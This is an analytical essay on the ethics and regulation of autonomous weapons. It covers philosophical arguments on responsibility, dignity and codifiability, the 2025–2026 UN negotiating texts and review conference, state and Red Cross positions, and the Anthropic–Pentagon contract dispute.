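Even the best soldiers sometimes kill wrongly, so an accurate machine would still do what Sparrow describes, though rarely. He defends the first premise by saying that an army treats its enemy like vermin if nobody has to answer for the deaths it causes. He adds that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why it happened, and that the laws of war will lose much of their force if courts have nobody to prosecute.

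To defend the second premise, Sparrow considers each candidate for blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong target. If it learns from experience, they can neither predict nor control what it does, so he compares them to the parents of grown-up children. A commander accepts a known risk, as with long-range artillery, but has less control the more the weapon chooses for itself. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks such weapons resemble child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't fully control but are too young to take the blame.

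The obvious reply is that commanders are responsible for releasing the weapon. MacIntosh (2017) compares deploying a robot to sending out a soldier, a police officer or a lawyer whom we do not directly control, and notes that morality and law already regulate these relationships. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, likewise argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* calls Sparrow's picture of the machine incoherent, because the machine is supposed to make genuine decisions yet not be responsible for them.

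Child soldiers can make real choices without being fully to blame for them. But when a ten-year-old soldier kills a civilian, most people blame the adults who armed him, so comparing autonomous weapons to child soldiers supports holding commanders responsible. Sparrow later wrote that his argument probably depends on a richer kind of autonomy, and that some weapons in early development have no agency. A weapon can also be accurate without having aims of its own.

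Even so, a responsible commander may have done nothing wrong. Suppose she has good evidence that the weapon makes one mistake in 100 attacks, uses it where that risk is justified, and it kills a shepherd. She can explain her decision, but it would be unfair to punish her. It can also be unfair to punish a soldier who makes a reasonable mistake. Sparrow accepts that some accidents in war leave nobody to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically have this result.

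People do not always answer for their own decisions either. The Pentagon disciplined no one for the 2021 Kabul strike, although people had chosen the target and fired the missile. But investigators could ask the observers what they had seen and why they thought it was suspicious. After an autonomous attack, investigators would need records of what the sensors detected and which features matched the target profile, and they would also need the commander's reasons for using the weapon there.

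Another reply is to assign responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", by which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. Strict liability would similarly make a state or manufacturer pay for wrongful deaths even if nobody could prove it was careless. Several parties could also share the cost. These arrangements would compensate families and give armies a reason to be careful. They are less suited to criminal punishment, because imprisoning a general for an accident would be unfair even if he had accepted responsibility in advance. Making him resign after a serious failure would be less unfair if he had agreed to those terms.

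Sparrow points out that a version of the problem arises even when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may fire at an icon that a computer has labelled as hostile, and if the label is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame. Officers who approved Lavender's names after 20 seconds, as one Israeli officer described, would be in a similar position. Requiring someone to press a button therefore does not settle who is responsible. Sparrow's argument supports requiring a named commander who knows what the weapon can attack, how often it errs in the kind of place where it will be used, and who is likely to be there.

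### Does a machine's attack insult the person it kills?

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued that a human target facing a machine has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, quote this as part of his case that autonomous weapons treat people like objects. Peter Asaro, an American philosopher of technology, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* that people have a duty not to delegate the authority to kill to a machine. A person must judge in every case whether lethal force is legitimate. Their concerns can be combined into one argument:

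1. An attacker owes even a lawful target respect as a person.
2. Respect requires that someone who understands the value of a human life decides to take it.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects its target, nobody with that understanding decides to kill that particular person.
4. The attack is therefore disrespectful, even if the target is lawful.

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow traces the first premise to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought that people must treat each other as persons even in war. On this view, by distinguishing fighters from civilians, soldiers recognise that some people have a right not to be attacked. A machine may sort people just as accurately without recognising anyone's rights.

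But many ordinary weapons also kill without anyone considering the individual victims. Sparrow admits that an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates rarely knows whom it will kill, and that a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If the officer can still respect the people at the coordinates, a commander who releases an autonomous weapon can apparently respect its targets too. Jenkins and Purves, in a 2016 reply also titled *Robots and Respect*, call the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist, similarly concluded in 2019 that autonomous weapons can violate dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, and she advised opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

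Heller also compares autonomous weapons with older ones, such as CAPTOR, a sea mine that releases a torpedo, and with "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place where enemies may be hiding. Schwarz and Renic reply that a soldier who fires into a wood without knowing who is there still understands what it means to kill a person. The commander who releases an autonomous weapon understands this too. However, the soldier may see someone surrendering and stop firing. The commander may be too far away to see this when the weapon finds its target, but so is a gunner shelling a distant trench.

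Sparrow therefore offers a second version of the argument, based on social convention. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no pain, but it is a war crime because people understand it as contempt for his humanity. Sparrow thinks people see sending a robot to kill in much the same way, and cites a survey that found strong hostility to the idea. He concludes that this is enough to justify a ban, but concedes that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics might like.

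It is hard to know what people are hostile to. Some may object to the machine's errors because they imagine a clumsy robot that shoots children by mistake. Pollsters could ask them to assume that the machine is as accurate as the best soldier. If they were still hostile, that would be better evidence for Sparrow's view. Conventions can also change, and soldiers who have spent years around autonomous drones may no longer find them more insulting than shells. But a convention can matter while it lasts, as the rule about corpses does.

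Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, argue that using these weapons insults enemy soldiers because it breaks an unwritten contract between combatants. Under that contract, soldiers on each side give up only their right not to be attacked by other humans, so a commander who sends a machine to kill them goes beyond what they gave up. An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes a related argument for a total ban, that machines can never have the same duties as the people they fight and so cannot share the rules of war with them.

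The contract is hard to verify, because soldiers never negotiate its terms. They already face mines and homing missiles, and it isn't obvious that they have accepted being killed by these but not by a more selective weapon. Civilians are not parties to the contract, so it cannot explain why killing one by mistake would be worse when a machine does it than when a pilot does.

The dignity argument is most convincing for killing at close range. The law allows a soldier to shoot an enemy who is washing in a river, but the soldier might look at him and decide not to. The accurate machine would spare everyone the law protects, but it would not feel the reluctance that sometimes leads soldiers to spare a lawful target. Its designers could program it to spare enemies who are bathing, but only if they had anticipated that situation.

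### Does it matter why the weapon fires?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, think that a correct decision to kill can still be objectionable if nobody makes it for a good reason. They illustrate this with a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain group. He follows every rule and shoots only lawful targets, but most people would not want him in uniform. They would also be uneasy about a sociopath who feels no hatred but gives no moral weight to the lives he takes. The argument is:

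1. Whoever decides to kill in war should do so for morally good reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon selects people to kill but cannot act for moral reasons.
3. There is therefore a serious objection to letting it select them.

The argument draws on an old idea in just war theory that fighting rightly requires the right intention. Purves and colleagues accept, with regret, that armies cannot always screen out sociopaths. But they distinguish failing to exclude a few sociopaths from adopting a policy of deploying thousands, and they liken an army of autonomous weapons to the second case.

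An opponent can reply that the reasons that matter are those of the people who deploy the weapon. A bullet has no reasons, and nobody thinks this makes shooting worse. If a commander releases a weapon to stop rockets from hitting a town, protecting the town is a good reason for the attack. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* adds that a machine can't act for bad reasons, so it may be preferable to ordinary troops, some of whom hate the enemy. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects Purves and colleagues' argument as unsound.

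Purves and colleagues could answer that the commander has a reason for the mission but not for each death. Whether this is true depends on what the weapon does. If the commander orders the weapon to destroy any tank of a certain type in a stretch of desert, the same reason covers every tank it hits. But suppose the weapon finds a tank beside a bus and calculates that destroying the tank is worth three passengers' lives. The commander never considered that trade, so nobody had a reason for accepting those three deaths. The weapon would not have made this calculation if the commander had ordered it to hold fire whenever it detected civilians.

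Landmines raise a problem for Purves and colleagues. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, but a smarter mine that could recognise a child and not explode would choose its victims, so their objection would apply only to the smarter mine. They accept this, but say that the smarter mine could still be better overall because it spares civilians. Even so, it is strange that adding a feature that protects children creates a new moral objection. The objection is more persuasive when a machine weighs one life against another than when it only rules targets out.

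### When do saved lives outweigh these objections?

Purves and colleagues think their objection is a strong reason against letting machines make life-and-death decisions, but one that could be outweighed if the machines made significantly fewer mistakes. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues, by contrast, that any case for a ban must outweigh strong moral reasons in favour of these weapons.

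Even a machine that is only as accurate as people can save lives, because it has no crew. Suppose human crews would wrongly kill ten civilians in a campaign and lose five of their own members. Equally accurate autonomous weapons would also wrongly kill ten civilians, but no crew members would die. An objection based on dignity or reasons would then have to justify five more deaths. If the weapons wrongly killed only six civilians, it would have to justify nine. Where the radio link is secure, though, a remotely piloted drone can often protect soldiers just as well without letting a machine decide to kill.

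Sparrow rejects this kind of arithmetic. He argues that an army that deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse itself because other armies kill three, and he suggests that the proper standard is perfection. He is right about deliberate and negligent killing. But a commander who uses a carefully tested weapon in a suitable place may be neither cruel nor careless, even if the weapon makes a mistake. If she could have used a weapon that makes fewer mistakes, the victims' families could reasonably ask why she didn't.

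Some defenders appeal to what civilians would choose. Sparrow discusses a claim by the writer Brian Williams that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Defenders could say the same of autonomous weapons. Sparrow answers that such consent is coerced, because the villagers must choose between two threats that they did nothing to bring about. Their preference therefore cannot justify attacking the village, but if an attack will happen anyway, it is a good reason to use the weapon that endangers them less. Jenkins and Purves similarly suggest that respect may favour a weapon that kills fewer civilians.

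### Killing without passion

Renic and Schwarz point out that officials calmly organised some of history's worst killing. They think supporters of autonomous weapons overlook this when they say, as they often do, that machines would not kill out of rage or fear. They describe how the British fought guerrillas in the Second Boer War through systematic drives run like a sporting shoot, with a weekly "bag" of killed, wounded and captured. The British also cleared women and children from the land. In such campaigns, officials put people into a category, gave them no chance to show that they did not belong in it, and divided the work among many people.

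Renic and Schwarz object to "intensified systematization", in which calculation, classification and efficiency come to dominate killing. They do not object to all military organisation, since the laws of war are themselves a system of rules. In their view, autonomous weapons reduce a target to a set of data and weaken the moral agency of the people who run the system. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research project at Utrecht University, summarises the second effect as a loss of control and of a sense of responsibility.

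A defender can reply that the British campaign was cruel because of its aims, and that an accurate machine would not have attacked women and children. But the machine is accurate only at finding what its target profile describes. If officials wrote a profile for every man of fighting age, it could find those men very accurately. Soldiers given such an order sometimes refuse it or tell a journalist, while a machine would carry it out as long as a few people were willing to write the profile. A programmer could design the machine to refuse such orders, as Arkin proposes, but the same government could have that safeguard removed.

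This makes the argument strongest against governments that want to kill unlawfully and weaker against an army that uses narrow profiles and lets outsiders inspect them. The historical cases show that systematic killing can be monstrous, but people carried it out without autonomous weapons, so the cases don't show how much autonomy would add.

The same concern applies to decision-support systems. In their 2025 reply to Heller, Schwarz and Renic cite a report that people using Maven could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. A person approves every attack, but the work is as repetitive as the killing that Renic and Schwarz fear from autonomous weapons.

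### Missiles, vehicles and buildings

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn that an objection to one kind of military system may not apply to another. They add that the system alone rarely determines whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter more. The table therefore shows what each argument above would allow an accurate weapon to select for itself.

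| Argument | Where the line falls | Incoming missile | Crewed tank or warship | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named, informed commander | Acceptable if the commander knows what else is flying nearby | Acceptable in an area where the commander can foresee what the weapon will hit | Acceptable only if the commander knows who uses the buildings it could hit |
| Dignity | No machine targeting of people | Acceptable, since nobody is on board | Wrong on a strict reading, because of the crew | Wrong if people are probably inside |
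| Right reasons | No delegated discretion over killing | Acceptable | Acceptable only if the weapon matches a fixed description and never weighs lives | Wrong if the weapon must judge the building's use or the value of the lives inside |
| Systematic killing | No mass killing by category, even with hurried human approval | Acceptable | More doubtful as the number of attacks grows | Wrong for long lists that nobody examines properly |

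Missiles are the easiest case because they can be destroyed without killing anyone. Sparrow also classes the Phalanx gun as an automatic system, simpler than the weapons that worry him. But a missile defence system can mistake an aircraft with people in it for a missile, as a Patriot battery did when it shot down a British Tornado in 2003. All four arguments therefore permit missile defence most clearly where no aircraft could be mistaken for a missile.

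The question is harder for weapons that target vehicles. *War criminality* (2022), by the British campaign group Article 36, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, as opposed to, say, military vehicles, and on any that people cannot meaningfully control. But a tank has a crew, and a machine that destroys it will probably kill them. A defender of this distinction could say that the weapon targets the tank and would not attack the crew if they climbed out. This is a real difference, but it does not help a crew that has no time to get out.

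The better reason for treating vehicles differently is practical. Sparrow notes that tanks, and to a lesser extent ships, have distinctive shapes and radar or heat signatures, and that confining a weapon to a marked "kill box" could greatly reduce the risk of unlawful attacks. Even then, he warns, children may climb on an old tank in a playground, and a crippled warship may look the same on radar as a working one. A weapon assumed to be accurate would recognise these exceptions and identify people just as reliably, so this reason would disappear. A ban on targeting people that still allows attacks on crewed vehicles therefore depends partly on the limits of real machines.

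The most important question in an attack on a building is whether a person or the weapon chooses the target. A commander who selects one building and sends a missile to it has not left the weapon any choice about whom to kill, so the right-reasons argument does not apply. A weapon that searched a town for enemy headquarters would have to judge who used each building and whether destroying it would justify killing the people inside. Even if it judged as well as the best officer, it would be making decisions that Purves and colleagues want left to people.

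## Where do states, the Red Cross and AI companies draw the line?

Governments have mostly argued about whether armies can use autonomous weapons lawfully, and much less about whether a lawful attack by a machine would still be wrong. A UN expert group adopted its final report on these weapons on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, the negotiators cut the reference to ethical considerations.

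The group's task was to write "elements of an instrument", meaning provisions that could later go into a treaty or a non-binding declaration. It met for 30 days over three years. The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had to agree by consensus, so a single government could block any sentence. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, described the result as a collective product that was no delegation's preferred outcome, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

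### Which weapons the UN text covers

The group worked from a draft that the chair kept revising. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. The definition still covers a weapon if a person has set the target's parameters, or if people use it only to damage objects.

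The definition changed before the group adopted it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained for the record on the last day that the new version covers weapons based on what they can do, not what their makers intended. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the definition by selling a drone as remotely piloted if it can also find and attack targets by itself.

The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". If planners pick out three rocket launchers in one yard and send a weapon to destroy them, the weapon seems to fall outside the definition because people selected the group. A weapon sent to attack any launcher it finds in a valley meets the definition, because the weapon selects which launchers to hit. The exception resembles the American category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

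Türkiye joined the consensus but recorded several reservations. It said the word "must" in the report only restates obligations a state already has, and that "control and human judgment" should not mean constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

### Prohibitions and operational limits

The December draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war. It also prohibits attacks on civilians and the use of a weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances.

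Whether a weapon passes this last test depends on where and when an army uses it. A munition that attacks tracked vehicles may have foreseeable effects for half an hour in an empty desert. In a farming district at harvest time, its users may be unable to predict what it will hit. The draft would allow the first use and prohibit the second.

For weapons that pass, the draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It lists measures by which states should ensure this:

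- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations.
- Users limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and the number of attacks the weapon can make autonomously.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
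- Users keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Under other provisions, states should test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators, review major modifications and guard against automation bias. They must also have effective ways to investigate incidents that may have violated the law of war.

The adopted report keeps much of this structure. Human Rights Watch says the report retains restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgement. According to In den Bosch's summary, it also specifies how people exercise that control and judgement, and covers measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life. But according to a later article from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, the report does little more than repeat existing law.

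The chair and Türkiye referred to "control and human judgment", whereas the December draft had "human judgement and control". In the new order, "human" clearly describes only the judgement. This may have made the phrase easier for the United States to accept, since it rejected the term "human control" in March, but neither speaker gave that explanation.

### What the negotiators removed

Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. It reports that the final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The December draft referred to ethical considerations but did not include these four terms. They appeared in the July 2026 draft, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), and negotiators removed them in the last days of the talks.

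| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | What happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical considerations | People assessing an attack should give them "due regard" | Negotiators removed the reference |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Not mentioned | The July draft included them, the final report does not |
| Design and development | States must take the prohibitions into account in both | Negotiators removed the references |
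| Applicable law | International law, "in particular" the law of war | Only the law of war, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | States shall refrain from all three if a weapon cannot be used lawfully | The chair deleted the paragraph |
| Types of target | Military objects only | The restriction was missing by July |
| Understanding the weapon | States should ensure that its capabilities, limits and effects are understood | It must be possible to understand its use and effects |

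The four dropped terms concern things a commander or investigator might need to know. A weapon is predictable if its users can foresee what it will do, reliable if it does so consistently, explainable if they can find out why it chose a target, and traceable if they can reconstruct the steps that led to the attack. On 3 September the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard these as agreed legal terms with a shared meaning, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript. He tried to save the paragraph by adding definitions, but the group adopted the text without the terms the next day.

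The objection had some merit, because vague terms can cause trouble in a legal text. But states have applied "feasible" and "excessive" for decades, and those terms are vague too. Traceability could be defined quite plainly, for instance as a requirement that the weapon record which sensor data matched its target profile.

The change from "understood" to "can be understood" received less attention, though it is directly relevant to knowledge gaps. The chair argued that nobody can ensure that another person understands something, but a state can still train operators and test them before they use the weapon. Under the weaker wording, a manual that explains how the weapon fails in snow might be enough, even if the officer who launches it in snow has never read the manual.

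The chair said the passage on manufacture and transfer was deleted because of a wording problem. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the text. Armenia had wanted a provision on the risk that buyers would divert such weapons to others.

### The Red Cross proposals

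In an advocacy paper, the ICRC calls for a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the types of targets and the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

The August working paper gives reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful killings. Fighters become protected when they are wounded, sick or surrendering, and the weapon may not detect this in time. The ICRC also warns that such weapons, if developed, could be used in law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals could acquire or modify them too.

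Its proposed ban covers any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any weapon with a target profile that represents people. The second clause would ban a drone that searches for the outline of a man with a rifle. A drone that searches for tanks would remain legal, even though tanks have crews.

The ICRC would also confine autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Its example of a target this would exclude is a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for a day. The bus may be a lawful target while they ride in it, but unlike a tank, it becomes civilian again when they get out. It looks the same afterwards, so a weapon still using the earlier target profile could kill a busload of civilians.

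This rule would prevent one kind of error caused by stale information, because a machine could no longer attack a house for having once been a headquarters. A machine could still mistake a crane truck for a launcher, so the ICRC also wanted to keep the provisions on predictability and reliability, along with testing in variable conditions. The main drawback of its proposal is military, since an army could not send an autonomous weapon to search for a civilian truck carrying ammunition, even in open country where the attack might endanger nobody else.

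### Why the United States and Russia resist new rules

American policy is based on Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Legal analyses by the Lieber Institute (2026) and Sari (2026) cite the January 2023 version and mention no later revision. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and legal reviews, but it doesn't ban any class of autonomous weapon.

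During the March 2026 talks the American delegation proposed to replace "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care". Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes three arguments that the delegation makes repeatedly:

1. Existing law already requires human judgement in distinguishing targets, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions.
2. Fixed standards of control could put American forces at a disadvantage against enemies who do not follow them.
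3. People remain accountable throughout, from the lawyers who review a weapon to the commanders who use it.

The United States also says that no single threshold of human control suits every weapon. A system that shoots down drones may need less human input during an attack than a munition circling over a city. This is a good reason not to require ten minutes of review before every shot, but a weaker reason to reject a ban on targeting people, because that ban sets no threshold of control and would still allow defences against missiles and drones.

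The argument about enemies has some force too, because a state that limits itself may face one that does not. But a treaty is meant to bind both sides, and the United States and Russia oppose the one under discussion. In their Lieber Institute article, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani sympathize with the American wish for flexibility. But they think human review may become a formality in a long war with thousands of targets, as reports from Gaza suggest. They recommend minimum review protocols and stricter control for high-risk functions.

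Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that international law already applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. It expects the weapons to reduce harm, though no country has published a comparison with human crews that would show this. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. An army could then count a single press of a launch button as control and claim to comply.

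At the same meeting, China supported developing rules for new technologies within the convention and asked for a next mandate that all members could accept. In its brief statement, it neither endorsed nor rejected a binding treaty. Britain also wanted to continue within the convention and preserve the consensus, and did not call for treaty negotiations in its statement.

Austria has been among the most active supporters of a treaty. It told the meeting that another mandate only to discuss the issue would not resolve the remaining disagreements, and that states needed a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". It also warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, In den Bosch has described another argument for new rules: existing law places duties on states and individuals but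 not on machines, which may leave gaps in accountability.

### The November conference

Treaty supporters had hoped that the convention's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November 2026, would start negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting talks on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

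Support for a treaty had grown, although published counts measure different things.

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Moving towards negotiations on the basis of the chair's draft |
| March 2026 | Over 70 | A binding standard of human control |
| September 2026 | 76, of which 70 belong to the convention | Moving to negotiations on binding rules |
| October 2026 | 163 | A resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for an instrument |
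| November 2026 | Over 100 | A new treaty |

The 42 states endorsed a statement delivered by Brazil, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The October figure comes from the Red Cross, which urged states to act on the call by 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, Anews reports. The committee deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. A vote there shows broad political support, but it cannot force the convention's members to negotiate.

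The 70 members that favoured negotiations in September formed a majority of the convention's 128 parties, but they could not overrule the states that objected because the convention decides by consensus. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stronger limits by dragging out the talks and that the United States also opposed binding rules. Ukraine, which is fighting with increasingly autonomous drones, was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one.

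On 21 November, the conference gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The members chose "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate.

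Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

Both judgements are reasonable. The new group has to produce an instrument rather than just list elements of one, as the old group did. But the states that blocked a negotiating mandate can also block the instrument, or agree to it only if it stays voluntary. Supporters could write a treaty without them in another forum, though Russia has called that counterproductive. It would bind only the states that joined it, and some of the largest developers of autonomous weapons would probably stay out.

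### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

An AI company can also set limits by refusing to let customers use its software for certain purposes. In early 2026 Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Mako and Al-Thani report that the Pentagon resisted additional contractual restrictions on both and insisted on access for "any lawful use". OpenAI, a competitor, then reached an agreement that referred to existing policy requirements for human control. Mako and Al-Thani's short account omits Anthropic's reasons and the legal status of the dispute.

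No treaty specifically prohibits autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 permits them after review. A contract for any lawful use would therefore let the Pentagon put a model into any autonomous weapon it could lawfully use. Anthropic's restriction would have ruled this out however well the weapon performed in tests.

OpenAI's reference to existing policy falls somewhere between the two. If that policy is the Pentagon's directive, it requires appropriate human judgement but does not require a person to approve each target. Unless the contract fixes the policy as it stood at signing, the Pentagon could also loosen the restriction by revising the directive.

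The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that an elected government answers to voters for how it fights, while a company's managers do not. If every supplier could veto lawful missions, commanders might discover mid-war that their software would not do what they needed. But a supplier may know better than its customer how often a model fails, and it shares responsibility for the result if it sells a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. A published refusal before the contract starts is also much less disruptive than one during a battle.

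Neither restriction would much affect decision-support systems. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover Maven's part in the Minab strike, because people approved the attack. To cover that kind of use, a contract would have to specify what people must check before acting on the software's recommendations.

An army can also get around a company's limit by turning to another supplier or building its own model, and many autonomous weapons need no language model at all. A treaty or a national law could bind every supplier.

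### How each position treats time

None of these positions gives a minimum time for checking a target. The December draft has two provisions about time. Users must limit how long a weapon operates, and either people must be able to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner" or the weapon must be able to stop itself. A limit on duration reduces the chance that a family will move into the area after the commander last looked, but it does not ensure that the commander looked carefully.

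Suppose an officer releases 20 munitions in one minute, each allowed to attack one military vehicle within a small area during the next ten minutes. The officer has respected limits on target type, area, duration and number of attacks, but has spent an average of three seconds on each release. That may be enough if planners studied the area all morning, but if nobody studied it, the officer could hardly claim to have anticipated the weapons' effects. The draft does not specify how much preparation is enough, so investigators would have to work this out afterwards.

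The UN definition also excludes decision-support systems when a person selects the target. An officer who approves a name from such a system after 20 seconds is still bound by the general law of war, but the draft's rules do not apply to that decision. A treaty based on the draft would therefore not cover many of the hurried approvals that have attracted the most criticism.

The table compares the positions. For the September report, it relies on the chair's summary and on Human Rights Watch.

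| Position | What it forbids | What a human must know | How much time a human must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN draft, December 2025 | Weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, and uses whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit | The weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects | No minimum; deactivation must be timely or automatic |
| UN report, September 2026 | Weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | It must be possible to understand the weapon's use and likely effects | No minimum mentioned |
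| Red Cross | Unpredictable weapons, weapons that target people, and autonomous attacks on anything not military by nature | Enough to anticipate and limit the effects | Silent on a minimum |
| United States | Nothing beyond existing law, but weapons must pass testing and legal review | Enough to exercise "appropriate" judgement | Silent; the level of human input varies with the weapon and mission |
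| Russia | Nothing beyond existing law | Each state decides | Silent; each state decides the form of control |
| China, September 2026 statement | Nothing specific | Silent | Silent |
| Austria, September 2026 statement | Unacceptable weapons, which a protocol would define | Enough to remain in control | Silent |
| Anthropic's restrictions, as Mako and Al-Thani describe them | Fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | Not specified | Not specified |
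| OpenAI's agreement, as Mako and Al-Thani describe it | Uses that break existing policy on human control | Whatever that policy requires | Not specified |

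## Can the limits be specified in advance?

A treaty, directive or contract can limit an autonomous weapon only if the people writing it can describe, before the battle, what the weapon may do. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can do this for the moral decisions in an attack. This is the question of codifiability, or whether a moral or legal requirement can be stated as rules that settle new cases without further judgement. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a strict definition, under which the rules must be such that "the morally uneducated person could competently apply in any situation". A weapon's software would likewise have to apply the rules without a moral education.

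### The case against codifiability

Apart from their objection about acting for the right reasons, Purves and colleagues argue that a machine cannot exercise moral judgement at all. Philosophical Disquisitions sets out the argument like this:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement.
2. People cannot codify it.
3. A machine therefore cannot exercise it.

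To support the second premise, Purves and colleagues rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that moral judgement always depends on the particular case, not on general principles. Others accept general principles but think applying them takes judgement.

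Surrender is a good test of whether limits can be specified in advance. A rule against firing at anyone with raised hands is easy to write, but Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, points out that the signals of surrender vary between countries and kinds of military unit. A soldier has to recognise an intention to surrender, which troops may fake by raising their hands and then shooting again once the enemy relaxes. A weapon that always spared people with raised hands would be easy to trick, but one that ignored the signal after being tricked once would kill people who were really surrendering.

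A rule to attack anyone carrying a rifle causes similar trouble. The weapon will attack a shepherd guarding his flock, and a fighter who learns the rule will hide his rifle under a coat. Proportionality is harder still to specify, because a programmer would have to say in advance how many civilian deaths each target could justify. Destroying a bridge may bring a large military advantage while an enemy column is approaching it, and almost none an hour after the column has crossed.

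The first premise is weaker than the second. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that programmers can let a machine infer patterns from many sample cases without writing down any moral principles. This might give the machine something close to judgement, but it doesn't help people specify limits in advance, because they can't read the learned pattern as a rule and check how it would treat a new case.

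Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, offer a mathematical version of the objection. They construct a situation in which one of a robot's two choices is clearly better, but the robot provably cannot calculate which. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop running. No program can do this for every program. They admit that the situation is artificial. People have no general method for solving this problem either, so the proof gives no reason to prefer a soldier over a robot.

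### Keeping the weapon away from hard cases

A limit on use can keep an autonomous weapon out of situations that call for moral judgement, so the limit doesn't have to encode that judgement. For example, a navy that uses the weapon only against submarines doesn't need a rule about whether to attack a shepherd carrying a rifle.

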